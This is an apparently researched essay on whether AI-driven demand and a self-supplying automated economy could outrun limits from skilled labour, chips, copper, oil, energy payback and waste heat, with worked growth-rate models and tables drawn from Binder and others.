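A boom lets the growing sector pay more, so workers leave other jobs for it. People who earn money from the boom also spend some of it on local services such as restaurants and housing, which raises prices and wages there. A restaurant can pass higher wages on to its customers, but a furniture factory that competes with imports cannot, so it shrinks even if nothing about furniture has changed.

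When the supply of skilled workers is fixed, each doubling of a new sector's demand for them can raise wages more than the last. Suppose there are 100 electricians, 10 of whom work on data centres, and no more can qualify for several years. If data centres need 20, other employers are left with 80 instead of 90. If those employers cut hiring by about 0.5% for each 1% rise in wages, wages have to rise by about 27%. If data centres then need 40, other employers lose another 20 and wages have to rise by a further 78%.

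American construction data do not yet clearly show that data centres are crowding out other building. Spending on factory building fell between mid-2024 and late 2025 while spending on data centres grew. Crowding out could explain the fall, but high interest rates and the completion of several large chip plants could explain it just as well. If other builders were losing workers they badly needed, vacancies should also have been high, but construction firms had roughly 200,000 to 300,000 during most of 2025, well below the peaks of over 400,000 in 2022 and 2023. Weak demand for new homes had probably freed some workers. The vacancy figures cover every building trade, so they could hide a shortage of electricians in places with several large sites.

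Memory chips are much better evidence. AI processors use high-bandwidth memory, which takes about three times as much silicon per bit as the ordinary memory in laptops and phones. A manufacturer that moves 10% of its production to high-bandwidth memory therefore makes 10% less ordinary memory and gains only about a third as many bits. Between September and December 2025 the spot price of a common type of memory chip roughly quadrupled. In December Micron, one of the three main manufacturers, announced that it would stop selling memory under its consumer brand, Crucial, so that it could supply larger customers.

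Gorshkov and Hentov likewise find that the AI build-out is raising the price of consumer electronics. People who pay more for laptops are in much the same position as the manufacturers outside China who paid more for copper in the 2000s. Memory makers lost heavily in a 2023 glut, so, like turbine makers, they have reason to expand cautiously. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think that memory and processors could overtake power and buildings as the main constraint on AI in 2027 or 2028. If that happens, laptop buyers will compete with data centres for chips until new chip factories open.

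## Whether an automated sector could produce its own inputs

The AI sector has to wait for power stations and transformers partly because people build them, and the number of trained workers grows slowly. If machines could do the work of miners, electricians and builders, the sector could mine its own copper and build its own power stations. The supply of these inputs could then grow as fast as the sector itself. This *self-supply*, in which a new sector produces inputs it used to buy from the old economy, is the main reason to doubt that slow-growing inputs must eventually hold AI back.

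*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) makes the most detailed argument that an automated sector could produce its own inputs. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, thinks physical production has always grown slowly because factories can make more machines but not more workers. He argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost, would remove this limit, because an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot. The automated sector would then need nothing from industries that still relied on people.

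Hanson also expected growth to jump once machines replaced workers, but left open whether electricity or copper would be the next limit. Binder tries to answer this by counting what each industry needs from every other.

### How fast an economy could copy itself

Suppose an economy makes only machines and electricity. Making $1 of machines a year takes $0.20 of electricity and $0.50 of installed machines, 10% of which wear out each year. Generating $1 of electricity a year takes no fuel and $4 of installed machines, 5% of which wear out each year.

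If the economy makes $100 of machines a year, it needs $20 of electricity. It must therefore own $50 of machines for making machines and $80 for generating electricity, or $130 in all. Replacing the worn-out ones takes $9 of the year's output. The other $91 can go into new capacity, so the economy grows at 91/130, or 0.70 a year. (Like the rates for chips and power earlier, this is a continuous rate. It means doubling in ln 2/0.70, or about one year.)

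If electricity were free, the same economy could grow at 95/50, or 1.9 a year. Electricity makes up only a sixth of the economy's output but ties up more than 60% of its capital, so having to produce it slows growth considerably. Growth can still continue because the economy can always build more generators.

The same calculation works for any number of industries:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists the yearly output of every industry. A records the inputs each industry uses up per dollar of output, D the equipment it must replace, and K the equipment and buildings it must own. In the equation, all output goes into current production, replacement or new capacity. Only one growth rate g satisfies it with positive output in every industry. That is the *maximum reproduction rate*, the fastest an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. It is also called the von Neumann growth rate, after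 the mathematician who worked out how to calculate it.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) takes A, D and K from US government tables for 2017. The tables record purchases among about 400 industries, and Binder uses the 398 for which the industry and product categories match. Other official tables give each industry's equipment and buildings. Binder adds roads, water systems and public power plants, which private firms use without owning, raising the total capital stock from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

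If labour were free and factories kept their current hours, this economy could grow at 0.61 a year and double in 1.1 years. The actual economy takes decades to double, mostly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces and much of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Building many more factories today would be pointless because there would be no workers to staff them.

The result isn't specific to the United States. Binder repeats the calculation with coarser data for 18 rich countries and gets an average of 0.54 a year, leaving out Ireland and Britain, whose data look unreliable. Germany has the lowest rate, at 0.39.

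In the fastest-growing economy, construction would rise from 5% of output today to 20%, and machinery from 1% to 17%. Data centres would make up only 0.5% and robot factories 1.4%. An AI sector that supplied itself would therefore consist mostly of steelworks, machine shops and building sites, which it would have to take over from the old economy or build from scratch.

### Robots, computing and construction lags

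Binder assumes that a mass-produced humanoid robot costs $30,000 and works almost all the time at tasks that would pay a person $30 an hour. Such a robot would do about $260,000 of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks.

The computing needed to control the robots is harder to price. Binder uses Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that 10^15 operations a second would probably be enough to match a human brain. On that basis, a server with eight AI chips could replace about 130 workers and would cost $425,000, including its share of the data centre. Including these costs lowers maximum growth only from 0.61 to 0.56 a year. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, it falls to 0.33.

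But Carlsmith's plausible range covers a factor of 10,000. If a worker's job took 100 times as much computing as the central estimate, the server would replace 1.3 workers. At $70,000 a year per worker, the server would take nearly five years to pay for itself, about as long as many servers last. Binder's growth rates therefore depend on the assumption that AI able to do everything is also fairly cheap to run.

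The table adds assumptions one at a time. In the middle column, every factory is staffed around the clock, with normal stops for maintenance, and in the last column there are no stops. The third row doubles the capital that mining needs, to allow for poorer ores and a switch away from fossil fuels.

| Assumptions, added in turn | Current hours | Staffed around the clock | No stops at all |
|---|---|---|---|
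| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Some output consumed | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

With round-the-clock work, costlier mining and construction lags, the economy can grow at 0.59 a year. This is almost as fast as in the simplest case, because the longer working hours roughly offset the effects of costlier mining and construction lags.

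Construction lags matter because steel in a half-built factory produces nothing. Suppose capital would grow at a rate b if it worked immediately, but it starts working only after a lag of τ years. Growth then depends on how much capital there was τ years ago, and the steady growth rate g satisfies

g = b × e^(−gτ)

If b is 0.79 and the lag is half a year, g is 0.59. Binder's full model gives 0.58 for the same lag, so the short formula is a good approximation. With a two-year lag, g falls to 0.37. Long lags also make it much harder to speed up growth by other means. With a one-year lag, raising b tenfold from 0.79 would raise g only from 0.49 to 1.6.

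Builders add materials throughout a project, so the average lag is about half the construction time. The 0.59 in the table assumes that buildings take a year to construct, which gives a lag of six months, and that equipment has a lag of one month. A year is fast, but Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. If buildings took four years, growth without the extra mining costs would still be about 0.48.

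These lags are much shorter than the two-to-five-year wait for a transformer. Most of that wait is spent in a queue because there are too few transformer factories. An economy already growing at its maximum rate would have enough of them, but today's economy would need to build more, which takes time.

### How long the transition would take

A simple model shows how quickly a small automated sector could outgrow its dependence on the old economy. Let Y be the old economy's yearly output, which stays constant. Each year it invests a share s of that output in the automated sector, which also reinvests everything it makes. The sector's capital C starts at zero and grows by

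dC/dt = gC + sY

so that after t years

C = (sY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

If each unit of yearly output needs k units of capital, the sector matches the old economy when C reaches kY. Solving for t gives

t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gk/s)

With g = 0.6, k = 3 and s = 13%, the answer is 4.5 years. Lowering s to 0.1% raises it to 12.5 years. The table also includes results for slower reproduction and for a share of 2.4%, the portion of US GDP that the five largest AI spenders were forecast to invest in 2026.

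| Reproduction rate g | s = 13% | s = 2.4% | s = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.5 years | 7.2 years | 12.5 years |
| 0.3 | 6.9 years | 12.2 years | 22.7 years |
| 0.1 | 12.0 years | 26.0 years | 57.1 years |

When g is 0.6, cutting the old economy's contribution by a factor of 130 less than triples the length of the transition, because the sector soon makes most of its own capital. When g is 0.1, the same cut makes the transition nearly five times as long. By this formula, the sector makes more capital than it receives after ln 2/g years, or 14 months when g is 0.6, however large the contribution is. With g at 0.6 and the contribution uncut, only about a fifth of the sector's capital has come from outside by the time it catches up with the old economy. So if the sector could copy itself this fast, the old economy's slow growth would hardly matter after the first few years.

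The values of g and k are reasonable. Binder's rounded results from the same model are about five years for 13% and about twelve for 0.1%, and a g of 0.6 is close to the 0.59 in the earlier table. US fixed assets were worth roughly $50 trillion in 2017, or about 2.6 times GDP, so a k of 3 is slightly high. It is also too high for a g of 0.6, because a sector that grows at that rate by reinvesting everything must produce at least $0.60 a year for each dollar of capital, which limits k to about 1.7. With a k of 1.7, the two answers fall to 3.6 and 11.5 years.

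More seriously, the formula wrongly treats all output as interchangeable. About 13% of US GDP goes into buildings, equipment and housing, so an s of 13% would take all of that investment and leave nothing for repairing hospitals. Much of that 13% is also the wrong kind of output, because a firm that builds houses cannot easily make machine tools.

Binder's full transition model allows for this by dividing the economy into 71 industries, each limited by the equipment it has. It finds the investment plan that reaches maximum growth soonest without letting consumption fall below today's level. Machinery and metals can double within months because they start small. Electricity takes longest of the key industries because it is already a large part of the economy and needs a lot of capital. The table shows when the output of utilities, mainly electricity, would reach two, four and eight times its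 starting level.

| Scenario, before construction lags | Twofold | Fourfold | Eightfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, current hours | 4.1 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| Robots and computing priced in, current hours | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| Same, staffed around the clock | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

The second doubling takes 1.4 to 1.9 years because by then the economy has far more machine shops and steelworks. Construction lags averaging four to six months would stretch the fastest first doubling from 2.4 years to about four. If the economy also consumed half its output, the first doubling would take 4.3 years and the second another 2.3.

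Doubling in 4.3 years means growing about 17% a year. China's steel output grew that fast between 2000 and 2010 with human workers. No large country has expanded its whole electricity supply at that rate for a decade, and the later doublings would have to be much faster.

The full model probably makes the transition look too quick, because it assumes a planner who knows exactly what the economy will need. Turbine makers don't know that, and a wrong guess could leave them with idle factories. On the other hand, the model starts from today's economy, and by the time AGI exists, the AI build-out may already have added many of the power plants and factories the transition would need.

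Even a sector that could produce its own inputs would at first compete with other buyers for them. Binder expects investors in robots to outbid everyone else for machinery and builders, which would raise the prices of physical goods for a while and might lead more people to work in factories. The timelines in these models also start only when machines can do all the work. Until then, the AI sector depends on the old economy, and shortages of chips or power could delay that point.

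### Three stages of automation

Binder's model starts with full automation. Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), which they describe as a rough research note, considers what might happen before and after that point. They expect three stages: AI directing human workers, robots replacing those workers, and finally very small machines.

In the first stage, AI could guide manual workers through cameras and earpieces and plan the work of whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better guidance would make workers about twice as productive and that better management would make firms three times as productive. The number of manual workers could also double as office workers moved into jobs that AI could not yet do. Davidson and Hadshar put the combined gain at about tenfold.

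This would help most with skilled labour. A novice electrician with an expert AI watching every step might become useful long before finishing an apprenticeship, if licensing rules allowed it. The tenfold figure seems too high for physical output as a whole, though. The best firms are better partly because they have the best workers, so multiplying the two gains counts part of the effect twice. A crew that works twice as fast also needs twice as much copper and cable a day, and better instructions don't increase the supply of those materials.

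The second stage begins when robots can make more robots without human help. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways that the number of robots would then double in about a year. One estimate uses US manufacturing, which produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of capital, so it could make as much capital as it owns in about two years. Better management by AI might cut that time by half or more. This estimate leaves out the capital in the mines and power stations that supply the factories. Binder's tables include that capital.

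The second method compares the cost of a robot with the value of its work. A $100,000 robot that did $240,000 of work a year would pay for itself in five months. Building new robot factories that quickly would be very expensive, which raises the estimated doubling time to between one and two years. Assuming that AI would also replace the engineers and managers lowers it to about one year. For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

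Binder's estimate and Davidson and Hadshar's are both about a year, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they are not fully independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting their first method, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments. Both estimates also rely on the same basic fact, that a factory's yearly output is worth a large fraction of the value of its equipment.

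They differ mainly on whether the growth rate keeps rising. Binder keeps technology constant, so the rate eventually settles at a constant level. Davidson and Hadshar expect it to keep rising because industries usually find cheaper methods as they produce more. Suppose the first doubling takes a year, and every three doublings halve the cost of a robot, which doubles the growth rate. The first three doublings then take three years, the next three 18 months and the next three nine months. However many doublings follow, the total time never exceeds six years, so growth would become infinitely fast unless something else limited it.

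In their third stage, the limit is how fast very small machines can copy themselves. Davidson and Hadshar base their estimate on living things. Fruit flies can double in number within days, and rats in about six weeks. Flies show that fast replication is physically possible, but they are poor evidence that engineers could build something equally fast that also makes cars. Nobody has yet built even a slow version of such a machine.

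Current technology sets much lower limits. A solar panel takes roughly a year to produce the energy used to make it. If panels supplied all the energy and a quarter of it went into making more of them, their number could grow by only about 25% a year. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *The Industrial Explosion* accepts this limit for today's panels but sees no physical reason why future panels would need more than a day or two to produce that energy, since duckweed doubles that fast.

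### Tasks that machines cannot do

A commenter who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, objects that Binder's work shows such growth is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. The objection is fair, because the model calculates a maximum and does not forecast automation. Binder concedes that economists who predict slow growth may be right, but argues that they are then making a claim about technology, namely that full automation won't happen.

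Full automation is a demanding condition, since even a few essential tasks left to people would limit the sector's output. Binder replies that workers freed from other tasks could do these. If people still had to do one task in 20, and everyone moved to it, production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. By then, after more than four doublings, engineers would probably have automated the remaining tasks too.

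This reply works only if people can learn the remaining tasks quickly. Electricians make up about 0.5% of American workers. If wiring were the only job machines couldn't do, and everyone could learn it, the country could do about 200 times as much wiring. If nobody could retrain, the amount of wiring would grow only as fast as the number of electricians, which is officially projected to rise 9% over a decade. A shortage lasting a few years while people trained seems more likely than either extreme, and in that case the missing task would cause a delay.

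Engineers would also have to keep automating new tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023, even with machines improving as fast as they did. If a supply chain stayed 95% automated, its growth would eventually slow to the pace of its human workers.

### Fixed production methods, permits, saving and chips

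Binder's assumption that every industry keeps its 2017 methods probably makes the estimate too low. Firms chose those methods when workers were expensive and capital was cheap. A fully automated factory wouldn't need offices or canteens and could use cheap equipment that wears out in a few years. Older methods also needed less machinery per unit of output, since firms in 1947 relied more on labour. When Binder allows for such changes, the maximum growth rate rises to between 1 and 2 a year, though several adjustments are rough guesses.

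The same tables leave out everything that nobody manufactures, including land and legal permission to build. They also treat the United States as a closed economy that could make everything it imports, even the most advanced chips, with the equipment its own industries use. The model is therefore a good test of whether slow inputs such as steel and electricity can keep up, but we can learn very little from it about fixed factors such as land.

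Permits could limit growth even if robots built very quickly. The total capacity of American power plants is around 1,300 gigawatts. If regulators approved 100 gigawatts of new plants a year, capacity would take 13 years to double, and each later doubling would take twice as long as the one before. Binder nevertheless defends roughly annual doubling under heavy regulation, according to Forethought's summary of the interview.

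Binder's main argument is that restraint would not last. If one state banned automated factories, investors would build them in the next, and a country that held back for two years would face a rival with four times its production. Developers have so far responded to local bans on data centres by building elsewhere, but even Texas has since paused new grid connections for them. A small country that welcomed robots would also still need chips and ore from other countries. Competition makes a permanent worldwide ban unlikely, but local bans could easily last for years.

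High saving is a less critical assumption. To estimate how much people would choose to consume, Binder uses a standard formula in which the economy grows at (g − ρ)/η. ρ measures how heavily people discount the future, including the risk that they won't live to enjoy it, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The results in the earlier table fit a ρ of 0.10 and an η of 1.5. These values reduce growth from 0.59 to about 0.32 a year, so the economy would double in about two years instead of one.

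Even that requires reinvesting more than half of what the economy produces, several times the current share. Consumption matters less in the first few years, when a shortage of machine tools limits useful investment. In the transition model, electricity output still doubles within seven years even if the economy invests at most 30% of its output and construction lags last a year.

Investors would also have to keep funding the sector until it could support itself. In a model by Ricardo Caballero, over-optimistic investors can finance enough AI capital to move the economy permanently to a richer state, even if share prices later fall. If they lose confidence too early, the transition fails. An automated sector that still bought most of its equipment from outside would face the same risk.

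The case is perhaps weakest on chips. Binder, writing as djbinder on an online forum, doubts that chips would be a bottleneck, because they are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs and chipmakers could make up for long lead times by building more factories. But Binder acknowledges not having studied this in detail and says that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a broader industry. The tables do not separate the few factories that can make advanced AI chips from those that make ordinary ones.

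An input that makes up only a small share of capital can still limit growth if nothing can replace it. Suppose chip demand grows at a continuously compounded rate of 50% a year and a new chip factory takes three years to open. Demand will be about 4.5 times as large by then, so to meet it chipmakers must already be building new capacity equal to three and a half times what they have. They could do this only if they were confident that the demand would appear, and past gluts have given memory and turbine makers reason to be wary. Chip production could therefore delay self-supply for several years, although these figures give no reason to think it would prevent self-supply altogether.

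### How much labour AI's supply chain still needs

If self-supply depends on machines replacing workers all the way down the supply chain, researchers can measure how far this has gone, and *Explosive growth from substitution*, an online essay, argues that they should. It compares labour today with land before the Industrial Revolution. From the mid-eighteenth century, English land rents rose little while population, wages and capital grew quickly, so Bouscasse and colleagues could tell that land had come to matter less. Similarly, a fall in wages as a share of total costs across AI's whole supply chain would show that AI was becoming less dependent on people.

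A company's own wage bill can greatly understate how much its output depends on labour. Suppose a cloud company earns $100, pays $5 to its staff, keeps $35 for its owners and spends $60 on chips, power and buildings. If every supplier along the chain pays workers half of its value added, $30 of that $60 also goes to wages. Labour's total share of the $100 is then 35%, compared with 5% from the company's own payroll.

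Capital's share affects how much output rises when capital grows but the number of workers doesn't. If firms can replace workers with machines moderately well (an elasticity of substitution of 1), doubling the capital in a supply chain raises its output by 41% when capital's share is 50%, and by 87% when it is 90%. Output doubles only when the share is 100%, at which point production would continue even if everyone on Earth died, as the economist Philip Trammell told Epoch AI, a research organisation.

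Current figures are far from that. Trammell estimates that capital and labour each receive about half of spending on semiconductors, counting all suppliers, and that this split has hardly changed over time. The semiconductor data appear only every five years, so they miss most of the recent boom. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a set of indicators updated monthly, finds that capital's share of the electronics supply chain is flat or slightly falling.

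Official figures for the industry's own costs show a similar trend. Capital's share in computers and electronics fell from 34.0% in 2021 to 30.3% in 2024, according to *Computer and Electronic Products* (2025) in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database. For chips and other components, it was only 17.4% in 2022, according to FRED's *Capital Share for Manufacturing* (2025). These figures don't trace payments to suppliers, so they don't measure how much labour the whole supply chain uses.

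None of this suggests that the AI sector was close to supplying itself, but it is weaker evidence about how soon the sector could. When tasks complement each other and most become cheap, a larger share of spending goes to the tasks people still do. Labour's share of spending could therefore stay near 50% until shortly before full automation, or rise if data-centre builders paid electricians more.

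High profits can distort the measure in the other direction. If a chip designer doubles its prices, the extra income goes to its owners and counts towards capital's share, even though no machine has replaced a worker. Counting hours of work would avoid this problem. A steady fall in the hours needed to build a gigawatt of data centres, including hours worked in factories and mines, would be more direct evidence of progress towards self-supply.

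## Minerals, fuels and waste heat in a much larger economy

Even if robots ran the mines, an AI sector that supplied itself would still depend on a fixed amount of copper and other ores in the ground, as well as on fuel and sunlight. Its waste heat would also still warm the planet. Data centres use too few minerals today for these limits to matter much, but that could change if an automated economy doubled every year or two.

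### Data centres' share of mineral demand

Data centres will use about 740,000 tonnes of copper in 2026, or 2.1% of world demand, according to a Morgan Stanley forecast reported in SMM's *AI Data Centers as a "Super Engine" for 2026 Copper Demand* (2026). The IEA's forecast in *Energy and AI* (2025) was lower, even though it was for 2030. The Oregon Group's *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030* gives it as 512,000 tonnes, equal to 2% of total copper demand in 2024. The equivalent shares were 2% for silicon, 3% for rare earths (a group of metals used in magnets) and 11% for gallium, which is used in specialised chips. Morgan Stanley's forecast may be higher because the build-out has sped up or because the two forecasts count different equipment.

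Power lines for AI need copper too. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects these lines to use 1.1 million tonnes a year by 2030, about 4% of the 28 million tonnes of refined copper the world used in 2025. That would still be a fairly small share, and S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* finds that other new uses of copper are larger. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* attributes about 75% of the growth in demand for key energy minerals in 2025 to the energy sector, which uses them in batteries, grids and solar panels.

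The IEA finds that between January 2025 and April 2026, the prices of base metals such as copper and aluminium rose by a third, while the price of lithium more than doubled and that of tungsten rose sixfold. *Acid test* (2026), a Mining.com article, reports that copper passed $14,000 a tonne in May 2026. AI firms can easily afford these increases. Wood Mackenzie puts copper at less than 0.5% of the cost of a data-centre project, so doubling its price would add less than 0.5% to the total.

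### Poor ore, slow mines and export controls

A mineral can be scarce because miners have used up the best ore, because new mines take years to open, or because a government restricts exports. For copper, the main problem over the next decade is opening enough mines. The IEA estimates that supply from existing and announced mines would fall about 25% short of expected demand in 2035. The actual shortage will probably be smaller, because if prices rose, companies would open more mines and recycle more scrap, and some buyers would switch to aluminium.

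Mines take about 17 years to go from discovery to production, according to *Acid test*. The consultancy CRU forecasts that data centres' combined use of copper and aluminium will grow from 850,000–900,000 tonnes in 2026 to over 1.5 million in 2030, or about 15% a year. If their copper use grew at that rate from 740,000 tonnes, it would reach 8 million tonnes in 17 years. At 25% a year it would reach 33 million, more than the world uses now. Miners can develop known deposits sooner, but permits are hard to predict. In April 2026 Peruvian authorities revoked the permit for Tia Maria, a large copper project, and restored it 11 days later.

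Export controls can cause a shortage even when there is plenty of ore. By spring 2026, gallium and the heavy rare earths dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, which restricts their export. Poor ore would have raised prices in China too. China refines 95% of the world's gallium, so other countries have few alternatives in the short run.

Gallium supply also responds weakly to price, because producers mostly recover it as a by-product of aluminium and zinc. A higher gallium price would not lead them to refine much more aluminium, but refineries that now discard gallium could install equipment to recover it. Money is not the main obstacle to building new supply chains for such metals. The IEA estimates that reducing dependence on China for magnet rare earths would cost around $60 billion over ten years, less than two one-gigawatt data centres.

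Mines can also run short of their own inputs. More than 15% of the world's newly mined copper comes from sites that use sulphuric acid to dissolve the metal out of the ore. In 2026 the conflict in the Middle East effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, the route for about half of the sulphur traded by sea, and China banned exports of the acid. Some producers had only 30 to 60 days of sulphur or acid left.

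### What happens as ore gets poorer

A tonne of ore with a grade of 1% contains 10 kilograms of copper, so a mine has to dig and crush 100 tonnes of it to get a tonne of copper, ignoring losses. If the grade is 0.5%, the mine needs 200 tonnes. Halving the grade therefore doubles the rock and roughly doubles the trucks, mills and energy the mine needs. Smelting costs stay the same, because mills first turn the ore into a concentrate that is about 30% copper, whatever the ore's grade.

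*The AI Industrial Explosion* uses this rule as a compromise between two studies. One counted smelting as well as mining, and so found that energy use rises more slowly than the amount of rock. The other found that energy use in mining and milling alone rises faster, because poorer ore needs finer grinding.

The average grade of mined copper ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5% today, so miners now handle about four times as much rock per tonne of metal. Yet copper's price is about the same after inflation. It was roughly 17 cents a pound in 1900, which is more than $6 in today's money, and $6.32 in mid-2026. Bigger machines and better ways of separating the metal have roughly made up for the poorer ore.

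Such improvements may not be enough below a certain grade. The geologist Brian Skinner argued in 1976 that scarce metals such as copper occur in two forms. In ore with more than about 0.1% copper, the metal sits in separate mineral grains, which a mill can grind free and float off. In ordinary rock, single copper atoms replace other atoms inside the crystals, so extracting them means breaking down the whole rock chemically. That takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Iron and aluminium are so abundant that they have no such barrier.

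### Copper in an economy ten times larger

People have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper, and nearly all of it is still in use. Binder therefore assumes that an economy twice as large would need about twice as much in total. The table's second column scales up today's total in this way. The table also gives Binder's estimates of how poor the ore would become and how much more mining capital each tonne would take.

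| Size of economy | Total copper mined (million tonnes) | Ore grade | Mining capital per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 800 | 0.5% | 1.0 |
| Twice as large | 1,600 | 0.37% | 1.4 |
| Five times | 4,000 | 0.25% | 2.0 |
| Ten times | 8,000 | 0.15% | 3.3 |

The last row is doubtful because it requires another 7.2 billion tonnes of copper, and estimates of total resources, including undiscovered deposits, are only 5 to 6 billion. Binder also warns that the extrapolation probably no longer holds at this point, because the ore would be close to Skinner's barrier.

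Long before then, the economy could run short of mining capacity. To double in size while using copper as it does now, the economy would need another 800 million tonnes of the metal. Mines produce about 23 million tonnes a year, so supplying that much would take about 35 years at today's rate. To supply it in two years, mines would have to produce 17 times as much as they do today.

Aluminium could replace much of that copper. An aluminium wire needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Motors and transformers wound with it are about 1.3 times larger and heavier than those wound with copper. Replacing a tonne of copper in a cable takes half a tonne of aluminium, which requires about 7.5 megawatt-hours to smelt. At 5.5 cents a kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs about $400, while the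 copper costs more than $13,000. Substitution would therefore relieve a copper shortage while adding fairly little to demand for power.

Some minor metals are harder to replace. Dysprosium keeps magnets strong at high temperatures. Motors can work without these magnets, but they perform significantly worse. Dysprosium occurs mixed with other rare earths in fixed proportions, so to get enough of it, miners might have to process 50 to 100 times its weight in metals that few people want. Binder estimates that rare-earth mining would need seven times as much capital per tonne in an economy ten times larger.

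### How costlier extraction slows growth

In Binder's model of an economy that reinvests all its output, more capital for mining leaves less for everything else. The table shows yearly growth rates when factories run around the clock. These rates account for the cost of robots and computing but not for construction lags.

| Capital needed for extraction | Only oil and gas affected | Only copper, nickel, lead and zinc affected | All mining affected |
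|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 2 times | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| 5 times | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 10 times | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| 20 times | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.17 |

If all mining needed ten times as much capital, the economy would double in 2.2 years instead of about 10 months. Most of the slowdown comes from oil and gas, which use far more capital than other mining. With Binder's more realistic estimates for metals, growth falls by only about 0.02 a year. The table probably underestimates how much a sudden shortage of one metal could hurt, because it assumes that mines have had time to expand.

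Oil is the fuel most likely to run short. Binder estimates that people have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels and that 1,500 billion are still recoverable. About a third of the oil used so far went into building the factories, roads and machines that exist today. Building as much again would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including the oil people would burn for other purposes in the meantime. An economy five times larger would need 2,500 to 3,500 billion, more than remains.

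*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) lists 6,160 billion barrels of oil resources, probably because it includes oil that is now too expensive or difficult to extract. Even if all of it were usable, four times as much oil would allow only about two more doublings. Binder expects natural gas to last until the economy is eight to ten times larger. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate.

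### Growth on solar or nuclear power

A fast-growing economy would therefore have to switch to other energy sources fairly early. Binder models this by replacing the whole grid with a single source and assuming that electric machines use a third as much energy as the fuel-burning ones they replace. The rates below use costs projected for 2030, except for fossil fuels.

| Energy source | Growth rate (a year) | Doubling time |
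|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at today's costs | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Solar without storage | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Wind | 0.65 | 13 months |
| Fossil fuels, with five times the capital for oil and gas | 0.58 | 14 months |
| Nuclear | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.45 | 18 months |

Four hours of storage is too little to run factories through the night. Ember's figures for constant power in Las Vegas imply about 17 hours, and cloudier places would need more. An economy running around the clock on solar power would therefore probably grow more slowly than 0.45 a year. It would need fewer batteries if it stopped smelters at night, but more smelters for the same output. *The AI Industrial Explosion* notes that a real grid would mix several sources, which should reduce the need for storage, but would also need transmission lines and backup that the model leaves out.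 The rate for nuclear power is probably also too high, because the table ignores the years it takes to build reactors.

An energy source's *energy payback time* is how long the source takes to produce the energy used to build it, and this limits how fast the source can multiply. Suppose a solar panel has a payback time of T years and all of its output goes into making more panels. Each panel then provides the energy for 1/T new panels a year, so the number of panels grows at a continuous rate of 1/T. If only a fraction f of the output goes into new panels, the rate is f/T.

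Today's solar panels take roughly a year to produce as much energy as was used to make them. At that rate, the number of panels could double in about eight months if all their energy went into making new ones. Delays slow this growth because factories use the energy before the new panels produce any. By the earlier formula for construction lags, a half-year delay lowers the maximum growth rate from 1 to 0.70 a year.

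Engineers could probably make the payback time much shorter. Today's panels need glass and sturdy frames to survive outdoors for 25 years or more. An economy that doubled every year would have less use for that durability, because half of its panels would always be less than a year old. Thinner panels that lasted only a few years might take much less energy to make. But the payback time leaves out the energy needed to build the panel factories, which would also have to multiply. So even if a panel generated the energy used to make it within two weeks, the economy could not double that quickly.

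### Sunlight and waste heat

Sunlight limits how large a solar-powered economy could become. According to Nachtrieb and Smith, the Earth intercepts about 5.47 million exajoules of sunlight a year (an exajoule is a billion gigajoules). It reflects 30% and absorbs the other 3.83 million. People use about 633 exajoules of energy a year, so the Earth absorbs about 6,050 times as much. Energy use could therefore double about 12.6 times before it matched that amount. Erdil and Besiroglu's lower estimate, that energy use could grow a thousandfold, allows about ten doublings.

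People could collect only part of that sunlight. If panels covered all the world's land and turned 20% of the light that reached them into electricity, energy use could double about eight times. Covering a tenth of the land would allow fewer than five doublings.

Almost all the energy people use eventually becomes heat. Burning coal or splitting uranium releases heat that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel, and fusion would do the same. After about six doublings, this added heat would reach 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs and would directly warm the planet by about 0.7°C. Water vapour and melting ice would amplify that to perhaps 2°C, on top of any warming from greenhouse gases. Solar panels add much less heat because the ground would have absorbed most of the same sunlight anyway, though dark panels on pale desert sand do add some.

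The table shows how soon energy use would reach each level at different growth rates. The lowest rate is close to the recent growth of world electricity demand, and 0.15 is the rate Nachtrieb and Smith use for AI. The two highest rates are Binder's, with and without allowing for consumption.

| Growth in energy use (continuous, a year) | Years to 1% of absorbed sunlight | Years to all of it |
|---|---|---|
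| 0.03 | 137 | 290 |
| 0.15 | 27 | 58 |
| 0.32 | 13 | 27 |
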